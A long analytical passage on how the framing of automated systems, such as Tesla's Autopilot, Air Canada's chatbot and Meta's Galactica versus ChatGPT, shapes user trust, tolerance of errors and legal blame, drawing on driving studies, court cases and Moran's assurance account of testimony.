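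Singer and Jenness (2020) used this method in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Ninety people drove the same Cadillac for about 31 miles on a Maryland highway. Some had learned to use its partially automated driving system as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others had learned to use the same system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do. Both sets of materials included all the important safety information.

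| Measure | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, whole drive | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, whole drive | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after driving that the system ignores cars to the side | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

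(The driving figures come from four two-minute samples of video.)

After training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But in all eight situations the researchers described, including one where a deer was walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

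The evidence on reaction times is weaker. At the far end of the route, the system handed control back without advance notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. However, the researchers had chosen four seconds as the cutoff for their statistical test, and at that cutoff the difference was not significant. A researcher in the passenger seat also told some slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the delays being measured. Time with hands off the wheel is not in itself a sign of misuse, because this system allows it. The study therefore shows that the presentation made drivers more confident, but provides only weak evidence that it made them less safe.

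In a 2018 German simulator study that Singer and Jenness describe, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a more automated car. The people with raised trust spent more time looking away from the road, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the name. The AutonoDrive booklet also had a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and in a flat tone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) varied only the name, in a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers published in the *Journal of Safety Research*. Each driver heard two of five names for Level 2 systems and said which activities would be safe while each system was running. Drivers were most likely to call each activity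 safe when the system was named "Autopilot". Responses to the other four names differed less from one another.

But "Autopilot" was already famous as the name of Tesla's system. Drivers may have been responding to years of news about Tesla as well as to the word, and an invented name such as AutonoDrive has no such history. The survey also recorded opinions rather than driving. Together, the two studies are good evidence that presentation changes what drivers believe, but weaker evidence that a single word can do it.

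Recognising an exaggeration may not protect people much against it. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name oversold the system, but the group as a whole still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness don't report whether these sceptics were the ones with accurate beliefs, so the sceptics may have judged the system correctly while the rest were badly misled.

### When experience doesn't correct the claim

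After the drive, the two groups differed significantly on three of the eight collision questions, down from all eight. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident, while the AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight bend if the driver had set the speed too high, and 62% believed this afterwards.

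The drive had not tested that belief, because the road was quiet and the weather dry. People seem to have taken half an hour of smooth driving as evidence of abilities the system never had to use. A user who gets 50 good answers about colds from a medical chatbot could easily make the same mistake and trust its advice on drug interactions.

The outcome can be quite different if the failures do appear. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems, in which 51 people made three simulated trips over six weeks with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. One group had read an accurate description of the system, another a description that left out its problems, and the third a description that included problems that didn't exist. The group that hadn't been told about the problems began with more trust than the group that had read about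 imaginary ones. Its trust then fell with each trip and ended up the lowest of the three.

This contrast effect appeared over weeks rather than in a single sitting as in the travel-bot and GPT experiments. It supports the idea that overselling a system does more harm as people keep using it, though with about 17 people in each group the evidence is far from conclusive. Comparing the result with the Maryland study also suggests that makers lose trust by overselling mainly when users run into the system's limits, and that other users keep believing the claims until those limits matter.

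### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues studied blame for car crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most of them, one driver controlled the car and another monitored it, and each could be a person or a machine. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

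When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and it made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. When the main driver failed to swerve and the monitor also failed to step in, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants.

People seem to blame a machine less when its partner is human. When a machine was the main driver, people rated its blame at 68 if another machine monitored it and 57 if a human did, although it had done exactly the same thing. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 people, the human received only 2.6 points more blame than the machine.

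This matters for products that carry both a bold claim and an instruction to check. A chatbot that gives legal advice under a notice telling users to verify it is like a Level 2 car, in that the machine acts and a person is supposed to catch its errors. If the result carries over, the public will tend to blame the user who didn't check. But Awad and Levine didn't vary how the car was described, so their study can't show whether a grander description would shift some of the blame away from the user. They also combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company behind it, so the study can't separate blame for the machine from blame for its maker.

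Experiments that vary the claim and measure blame seem to be rare. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, come closest. They gave 478 people guidelines, attributed to AI experts, for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read the same three stories about AI helping with route planning, parking or steering, with only that word changed. The researchers had predicted that people would blame "trustworthy" AI less.

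They found no such effect. Blame averaged 3.50 out of 5 for AI labelled trustworthy and 3.52 for AI labelled reliable, and ratings of accountability were also nearly equal. Given the sample size, a difference in blame of more than about 0.14 points is unlikely. The label did lead people to expect the trustworthy AI to be easier to use and to think it more benevolent.

Descriptions may still affect blame. Both words are compliments, and neither makes a clear claim about what the system can do. "Expert" and "assistant" differ much more. Participants also rated only the AI, so the study could not have recorded any shift in blame between the driver and the manufacturer. A better test would describe one crash, call the system "Autopilot" for some readers and "Lane Assist" for others, and add a warning for half of each group. It would then ask separately how much the driver, the manufacturer and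 the dealer are to blame.

Blame can also spread to systems that nobody oversold. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on failures in public services such as benefits and law enforcement. People who learned that one AI system had failed expected another to fail too, but they generalised much less from one human official to another. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings. An agency with a cautious, well-tested system could therefore lose public trust because a different agency launched and publicised a bad one. The studies varied whether an AI system or a person had failed rather than how the system was presented, so it is an open question whether failures spread further when a system has been presented as an expert.

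### The Autopilot verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

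McGee's beliefs about Autopilot were remarkably similar to those of the drivers in Maryland. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he accepted that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that it was his job to watch for stop signs. But he still overestimated the system, testifying that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

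It is much less clear where he got that idea. A Tesla commercial had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had predicted in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard the prediction. He said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without using their hands.

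Tesla had also warned him repeatedly. The car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched on the steering function, and the manual restricted that function to highways and other limited-access roads. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on. The plaintiffs also used these facts against Tesla, since the company had recorded the misuse and still let Autopilot run on a road that its manual ruled out.

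In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay its share of the compensation, more than $42 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not divide the punitive damages by fault, because they are meant to punish a defendant's conduct. McGee had already settled with the victims.

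The driver's 67% share of the blame is consistent with Awad and Levine's finding that people blame the human more when both fail, but the $200 million in punitive damages does not suggest that the jury under-reacted to the machine's share. Tesla's claims may explain some of the difference. The jury decided whether Autopilot had a defective design and whether Tesla had failed to warn, and neither issue depends on the product's name. How Tesla described the product was more relevant to punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, written as the trial began, predicted that the claim for punitive damages would bring Musk's boasts before the jury, including one that Tesla's cars had "superhuman sensors". According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers also argued that choosing the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead.

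Tesla (2025) agreed that Musk's statements had influenced the jury and cited this as a reason to throw out the verdict. In its motion, the company complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had kept "hammering" his remarks about the future when the case concerned a 2019 car and a reckless driver. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much of the award reflects his statements rather than the design or the accusations that Tesla had hidden crash data, which the company denied.

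An earlier trial suggests that the name "Autopilot" was not enough by itself to make a jury hold Tesla liable. According to Marquette University Law School, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot concerned a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The clearest difference in the later case is that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, who had neither bought the car nor ignored a warning.

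Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the $243 million verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes it as the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot accident. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla again objected to the use of Musk's statements, but that Bloom found no new argument that justified overturning the verdict.

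Tesla has since appealed the verdict. In July 2026 Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the total to roughly $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also wants the verdict vacated, lists the appeal as pending.

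In a separate case, buyers are suing Tesla over its "self-driving" claims themselves. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla argues the buyers can't sue as a group without proof that all of them saw the statement on its website. McGee's case has the same gap in proof, which generally makes it difficult to blame a maker for its publicity. People form their idea of a product from its name, advertisements, news reports and friends, and can rarely say which convinced them.

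### When an institution puts its name to the answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada didn't allow such claims after travel, as explained on another page of its website, which the chatbot linked to in its answer.

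Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another.

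The chatbot's authority came from its host, Air Canada, which is the best source on its own fares. Nobody had presented the chatbot itself as an expert. If a general chatbot had given the same answer, Moffatt would have had a reason to check with the airline.

The tribunal was also much more lenient than the Florida jury toward a user who didn't check. Moffatt could have found the right answer with one click but bore none of the loss, while McGee bore two thirds of the fault. The difference seems right, since McGee had received repeated warnings and was putting other people's lives at risk, whereas Moffatt had no warning and risked only money.

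In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG released a report on how large organisations use AI agents. The report presented what appear to be an AI's inventions as KPMG's own research, and KPMG withdrew it in June 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that four organisations told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI incorrectly. They were Transport for London, the bank UBS, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, attributed the errors to hallucination.

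According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news item about GPTZero's analysis, only 5 of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 named real organisations or articles but had altered titles and invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero estimated that about half of the report's claims were invented or credited to the wrong company. For example, the report said that a chatbot at the airline Emirates could change passengers' bookings by itself, but the chatbot was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do this. GPTZero profits from alarm about such cases, but the organisations' denials support its main conclusion.

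The blame went to KPMG. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, mocked the firm for a report with "excellence" in its title, and neither Sherman nor Constantin blamed the model. Readers had trusted the report because of the firm's name, and the maker's claims about the model were irrelevant to them. A firm that sells expertise can hardly use its reliance on a machine as an excuse, because checking is a large part of what its clients pay for.

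The case also illustrates how authority discourages checking. The report stayed online for about eight months. The organisations that disputed it, unlike most readers, knew what their own software did. Other readers had little reason to check. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that researchers and journalists routinely cite reports from the four big accounting firms, and that such errors spread into what others write. Some of the false claims had appeared in ChatGPT and Gemini by the time KPMG withdrew the report.

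### Who gives the assurance

Courts and the public thus seem willing to hold a company to its own claims, and sometimes to claims a machine produces. Whether they should depends partly on what it means to tell someone something. The philosopher Richard Moran offers an answer, known as the assurance account of testimony, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005).

If you infer from a neighbour's umbrella that it will rain, and it stays dry, you made a poor inference and have nobody to complain to. But if the neighbour told you that it would rain, you have a complaint. On Moran's account, a speaker who tells you something gives you more than evidence. The speaker also accepts responsibility for its truth, and offers you that acceptance as a reason to believe it. You are then entitled to rely on the speaker, who owes you something if the statement is false.

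This explains why a claim of authority should shift blame towards the maker. A maker that says "you can rely on this" has accepted some of the responsibility that would otherwise fall on the user, so it can't then treat the user's reliance as simple carelessness. The account also separates two kinds of authority that an AI product can claim. One is the authority of an instrument such as a thermometer, whose reading is evidence, like the umbrella. The other is the authority of an expert, who tells people things. A maker who calls its program an expert is relying on the trust that people extend to someone who can answer for a mistake.

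One objection is that a language model can't be held responsible for what it says, because it can't pay damages, lose its licence or be ashamed. On this view, its statements carry no assurance, however confident they sound, and any assurance must come from the firm.

Moran's account can accommodate this by treating the firm as the speaker, much as the tribunal did with Air Canada. But the fit is imperfect, because Moran's speaker vouches for a particular statement, and nobody at Air Canada knew that the chatbot had made this one. The airline is more like an employer whose clerk gives a customer the wrong price. It agreed in advance to stand behind what the chatbot would say, and it could have chosen a better chatbot or none. KPMG fits the account better, because it published the statements as its own and could have read them first.

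The makers of general chatbots usually vouch for something weaker. When they say that a model is an expert, or that it is right 99% of the time, they vouch for the source but not for each answer. One wrong answer in a hundred doesn't break the promise of 99% accuracy, so a user harmed by that answer has no complaint on Moran's account. The promise of expertise is so vague that it is hard to say what would break it. An uncomfortable consequence is that the vaguest boasts create the weakest duties, even though they may raise expectations just as much. Overconfident job candidates benefit in a similar way when they show their confidence only in their posture.

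A maker that advertises an expert but adds in small print that users should verify every answer gives an assurance and withdraws it at once. Moran's account suggests looking at what the maker invited people to do, taking everything it said together. In the Maryland study, both groups had received the same warnings and could repeat the driver's duties, yet the enthusiastic presentation still made one group overconfident. Such disclaimers may do more to settle who gets the blame than to prevent accidents. A maker could then gain sales from a strong claim while its customers bear as much responsibility for errors as if it had claimed little.

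Tesla had never told Naibel Benavides anything, so any duty it had to her as a bystander must rest on something other than a broken assurance. The most plausible basis is the danger that a company creates when it makes drivers less careful. Tesla argued in its motion that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that punishing its maker will discourage such features. This is a serious argument about Autopilot's design, which is what the jury had to judge. It is a weak defence of the name, because the same system sold as "Lane Assist" might have brought in fewer sales but would have had all the same safety benefits.

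If danger is the basis for blame, the maker's share should depend on how much harm the claim added. In the example of the two programs, 80 errors got past users of the one labelled an expert and 50 got past users of the one labelled an assistant. The expert label therefore accounts for 30 of the 80 errors, or 37.5%, since the other 50 would have got through anyway. This share makes sense for a large group of users, but it doesn't show which 30 people would have checked if the maker had been more modest. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case faced this difficulty. Their own expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be "speculative" to say whether McGee would have been holding his phone at that intersection in a car without Autopilot.

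## Why Galactica was withdrawn and ChatGPT was not

Galactica and ChatGPT are often cited as an example of how framing affects tolerance of errors. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, and closed the public demo about two days later after scientists complained about its mistakes. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it presented as a conversation partner. ChatGPT also invented facts, yet it became one of the fastest-growing services in history. But nobody can say how people would have received Galactica if Meta had described it more modestly, just as nobody could say what a more modest description from Tesla would have changed in the Benavides case.

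If the descriptions caused the difference, this would be a very large-scale example of contrast. But the two systems also had different training, makers, users and uses, each of which could explain much of the result.

### What Meta promised

In *Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented the model as a solution to information overload. They trained it on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences, and marked every citation in the text so that it would learn to suggest which paper to cite. They argued that search engines only point to knowledge, whereas a language model could combine it and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

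Galactica's test scores were good for 2022 but poor for a reference work. The largest version wrote 68.2% of 434 well-known equations correctly when given their names, compared with 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It still got about 138 wrong, too many for a published handbook. Galactica scored 26% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully on subjects such as health and law. Two general models, OPT and BLOOM, scored 21% and 19%.

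Taylor and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the TruthfulQA result low in absolute terms, wrote that the model probably needed more work on citations before anyone used it in production, and advised against using it for general knowledge because that was not its intended use. According to TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta’s Galactica AI* (2022), the website also warned that there were "no guarantees for truthful or reliable output" and that some text might look authentic but be inaccurate.

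The publicity for Galactica was bolder than its paper. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, which reproduces part of an MIT Technology Review report, quotes Meta's promise that Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and generate Wiki articles. On launch day Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" (reproduced on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2022). Someone who read only the tweet would have expected a far better system than someone who read the paper's section on limitations.

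### Two days online

The Galactica demo opened on 15 November 2022, and within hours scientists were posting its mistakes. Vice reports that it cited nonexistent papers and attributed them to real researchers. AI Weirdness, a blog that collects odd machine output, asked it for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved. Galactica gave a 1939 work called "A History of the Laser". The book doesn't exist, and the laser had not been invented by 1939.

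Other errors were much harder to spot. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022), an article for The Conversation, describes two researchers asking Galactica to explain technical ideas from their own fields. It used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. The article concludes that a tool for explaining science is useless if only an expert can tell whether the explanation is right.

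Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, made the best-known objection. He asked Galactica about subjects he knew and wrote that its answers were always "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He worried that such text would end up in scientific papers and that researchers would be cited for work they had never done. The Decoder reports that he thought a hint about possible hallucinations was not enough.

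Most of Black's objection concerns the text itself, though it is often described as a complaint about broken promises. A fake paper could mislead a journal's reviewers regardless of the name of the software that wrote it, and ChatGPT could write one too. Mark Riedl, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, made the complaint that best fits the contrast explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him suggesting that Meta shouldn't name a model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, a fictional work containing all knowledge, unless people could trust it as a source. Meta's warning that the system made things up evidently lowered the linguist Emily Bender's opinion of the launch. She mocked the company for giving that warning while offering access to all of humanity's knowledge.

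The biologist Carl Bergstrom also blamed the presentation. In the MIT Technology Review report, which World Culture Pictorial reposted as *Why Meta’s latest large language model survived only three days online*, he traces the problem to Meta offering a kind of autocomplete as a source of facts. At least some critics therefore objected to the framing, but their comments don't show how they would have judged the same errors in a product presented more modestly.

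Some people objected to what Galactica wouldn't write, a complaint unrelated to hallucination. According to Vice, searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter. The lack of results for AIDS was an obvious gap in a science tool.

Meta took the demo down on the morning of 17 November. It said it had "paused the demo for now" and that researchers could still get the models. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

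### ChatGPT arrives

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT much more modestly on 30 November. It introduced a model that "interacts in a conversational way" and called the release a "research preview", free to use and intended to help OpenAI learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Users could enter a contest for the best feedback and win up to $500 in credits. In the first sample conversation, someone asked for help with faulty code, and ChatGPT's reply began with the caveat that it was difficult to tell what was wrong without more context.

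The first limitation OpenAI listed for ChatGPT was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which is very close to Black's description of Galactica. OpenAI added that the fault was hard to fix, partly because a model trained to be more cautious refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its launch. VentureBeat reports an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months and 100 million weekly users after a year.

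Those users found many errors. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longstanding critics of language models, wrote in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT made "all the same kinds of mistakes" as earlier systems. It couldn't reliably count to four or do one-digit sums in simple word problems, and it made things up. Marcus and Davis were surprised by how many people were testing it and posting the results, and noted that people had done the same with Galactica a few weeks earlier.

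The public looked for errors in both systems, but many people seem to have enjoyed doing so with ChatGPT. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* calls the resulting "sometimes-great, sometimes-troubling" tweets entertainment. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, describes users sharing both ChatGPT's fluent answers and its failures. The study treats the launch as a media event that gave people an occasion to work out what AI might mean for society.

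It also gives reasons why ChatGPT caused so much more discussion than earlier public prototypes, such as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. One is OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which built ChatGPT's abilities into widely used products. This helps to explain ChatGPT's later reach, but not why it stayed available in December 2022, because Microsoft added those features the following year.

### How Meta's researchers explain it

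A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave VentureBeat an explanation that closely resembles contrast: "The gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big." She said people suddenly expected a product and thought they could use it to write their papers, which Meta had never intended. She described the launch as low-key and said Meta had probably misjudged expectations. The TruthfulQA scores offer some support for her claim that Galactica hallucinated less than other models, though they don't include ChatGPT.

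Pineau's account makes the public's expectations sound more surprising than they were. Her colleague LeCun had announced on launch day that Galactica would generate papers. Ross Taylor, who led the research, says in Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that his team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to provide "a co-pilot for writing papers". People who expected help with writing papers had a good understanding of what Meta intended, but they were wrong about how well the system worked.

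Taylor puts more weight on how the team ran the release. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduces, he says that the team of eight, about a tenth of the usual size, was overstretched and "lost situational awareness". They released a base model, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions, and assumed in good faith that people would accept it "warts and all". The demo carried four disclaimers about hallucinations. The team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists asked about other things, and Taylor concedes that "we should have known better".

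Taylor told Lambert that the team knowingly took a risk by releasing the demo prematurely. They wanted to be first and to learn quickly how people would use such a model. They knew the public might not be ready, "especially with the Meta branding".

The demo's temperature setting probably made the invented citations worse. Temperature controls how often a language model picks something other than its most likely next word. Taylor says the team raised it to 0.7 for the demo, which improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. In a simplified example, the model gives the right paper a 60% chance and two wrong ones 25% and 15%. At a temperature of zero it always picks the right paper, but at 0.7 it picks a wrong one about 30% of the time. If Taylor is right, some of the most damaging errors came from a setting the team could have changed in minutes. A lower temperature wouldn't help,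 though, when the model's most likely answer is itself invented.

When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. LeCun blamed Galactica's critics, who he said had thrown "vitriol" at Meta and told it the model would "destroy the fabric of society". NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* quotes him saying that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other laboratories. If he was right, something other than the technology must explain why people received Galactica and ChatGPT differently, but he had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor.

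These recollections come from people defending their own work, and they disagree about who misjudged whom. But Pineau and Taylor both say Meta handled the release badly, and neither had much to gain by admitting it.

### Training and silly mistakes

The most important technical difference is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold conversations. A base model given the heading for an encyclopedia article about bears in space will usually just write the article. MIT Technology Review reports that Galactica did so as readily as it wrote one about the speed of light. Taylor and colleagues had mixed some questions and instructions into Galactica's training text, but these made up only 0.3% of it.

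For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers from the model, and OpenAI trained it to produce the kind of answers they preferred. OpenAI illustrates the result with a question about Christopher Columbus arriving in America in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier related model, wrote that he had come in 2015 and was very excited. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506 and then imagined the visit anyway.

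OpenAI chose that example to show ChatGPT at its best, but the difference matters because silly mistakes damaged parents' trust in the chatbot Dewey more than sensible ones did. Training of this kind should prevent some of the silliest mistakes. If it does, Galactica may have made more of the errors that damage trust, whatever its overall accuracy.

Taylor doubts that such training would have saved Galactica, given Meta's reputation. ChatGPT also still made mistakes a small child would notice, as Marcus and Davis's list shows. Training probably explains part of the difference, but it is hard to say how much, and its effect is hard to separate from that of framing. OpenAI could present ChatGPT as a conversational assistant because it had trained the model to be one. A base model described that way would have disappointed people in a different way. Taylor thinks the chat interface was a large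 part of ChatGPT's success.

### Who looked first

Many of Galactica's first users could catch its subtler errors, because Meta had built it for scientists and they asked it about their own work. ChatGPT attracted a general audience, and most people asking it about subjects such as tax law or the French Revolution could not have told a good answer from a slightly wrong one.

ChatGPT is a useful test of this explanation because its answers soon reached an audience of specialists. Within a week of the launch, users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had posted thousands of answers written by ChatGPT, and the site banned them. Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) says that ChatGPT's answers were correct too rarely and that posting them was "substantially harmful" to the site and its readers. The main problem it gives, in the passage that Willison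 (2022) quotes, is that the answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good". Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to see that it was bad, and the volunteers who checked answers couldn't keep up.

This is nearly the same objection that Black made to Galactica. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022) reported the ban on 6 December, when enthusiasm for ChatGPT was at its height. Comparing programmers with other ChatGPT users is better than comparing Galactica with ChatGPT, because the model, maker and launch were the same for both groups. The comparison suggests that expert readers turn against plausible errors even when the maker has promised only a conversation.

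On Stack Overflow, however, ChatGPT's answers appeared under a user's name, on a site that people consult for correct answers, and no longer looked like replies from an experimental chatbot. The ban also applied only to posting. Many of the programmers who supported it may well have kept using ChatGPT themselves, since they could test its code before relying on it.

Framing also affects who a model's audience is. Calling a model "for science" attracts scientists, who then find its errors. Framing would then reduce tolerance by bringing in readers who notice more errors, even if no reader felt let down by a promise. The experiments with travel bots and target detectors can't capture this effect because each participant saw a randomly assigned description.

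### Meta's reputation

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote a week after the withdrawal that distrust of Meta had contributed to the reaction. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he guessed that a less well-known or more trusted company "would have had more leeway". His example was Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and received little criticism. The example is only suggestive, because a strange picture and a false citation are very different errors. Ng thought it reasonable to judge a company by its record. Taylor agrees that Meta's reputation played a part, and says people still associated the company with the 2016 US election.

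Meta's own chatbot provides better evidence. BlenderBot 3, released in the summer of 2022, was sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial, and according to Fortune (2023) it brought Meta "a barrage of bad press". It was a chat program with no claim to scientific authority, so modest framing evidently did not protect Meta from scorn. The episode may also have made people less patient with Galactica a few months later. However, BlenderBot's worst output was offensive, and people may excuse insults less readily than factual errors.

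Meta released Llama three months after Galactica, and VentureBeat says Llama took the AI research world by storm. Meta's reputation can hardly have recovered so quickly, so reputation alone probably doesn't explain Galactica's reception. But researchers had to apply for access to Llama, and journalists couldn't simply open a web page and ask it questions. How a company releases a model may therefore matter as much as its reputation.

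### Questions outside science

Taylor's complaint that journalists tested Galactica outside its domain is fair for some of the most popular examples. People asked about the medicinal uses of Bigfoot's toenail clippings and the benefits of eating crushed glass, and someone requested a theorem on finding a girlfriend.

Cybernetic Forests' *The Purpose of a System is What it Does* objects that Meta had put the demo on a public website. A warning deep in a research paper would not stop the public from asking silly questions. More importantly, many of the damaging errors fell within Galactica's intended domain. Black and the researchers writing in The Conversation asked about their own research, and suggesting citations was one of the tasks Taylor's team had designed the model to do. Even if Galactica had refused every silly question, scientists could still have made the same complaint.

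A narrow domain does have a drawback, though, because people can fault a model for what it writes outside that domain. ChatGPT had no stated subject, so it was not open to this criticism. A science model that writes nonsense about Bigfoot looks like a failure, while a chat assistant that does the same may seem to be playing along with the user.

### What the answers were good for

ChatGPT was also useful for many tasks that don't depend much on facts, such as drafting letters or changing the tone of an email. A user can check a draft letter by reading it, but checking a summary of the literature means finding and reading the papers, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save.

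Suppose, for illustration, that a program gives a usable result 70% of the time, whatever the task. A usable letter saves 15 minutes, and reading each one takes 2, so the user gains 8.5 minutes on average (0.7 × 15 − 2). A usable literature summary saves an hour, but checking each one properly takes 50 minutes, so the user loses 8 minutes on average (0.7 × 60 − 50). A sensible person would keep using the program for letters and stop using it for literature reviews, regardless of how its maker described it.

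ChatGPT's greater usefulness may be the strongest of the rival explanations, because it accounts for both ChatGPT's growth and Galactica's failure. In January 2023, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* reported that ChatGPT couldn't distinguish fact from fiction, but this did not obviously slow its growth. People can accept that a system is unreliable and still find enough uses for it. But Galactica also had admirers. Taylor recalls a great many people using the demo, and Pineau was still getting requests for the model a year later.

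### A demo that was cheap to close

Companies decide whether to withdraw a system, so a withdrawal is only indirect evidence of the public's tolerance. Galactica's demo was free, and Taylor says language models were not a priority at Meta at the time. Meta lost almost nothing by closing the demo, since the paper and the models stayed available, and keeping it open would have brought more bad publicity. ChatGPT was also free, but Taylor describes language models as OpenAI's main business, and ChatGPT's million users were giving OpenAI the feedback it had launched the system to collect. OpenAI would therefore have had good reasons to keep ChatGPT open even if it had received as many complaints as Meta.

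When people posted sexist and racist answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI quickly added canned refusals and left the system running. Meta could presumably have lowered Galactica's sampling temperature, loosened its filter and put it back online.

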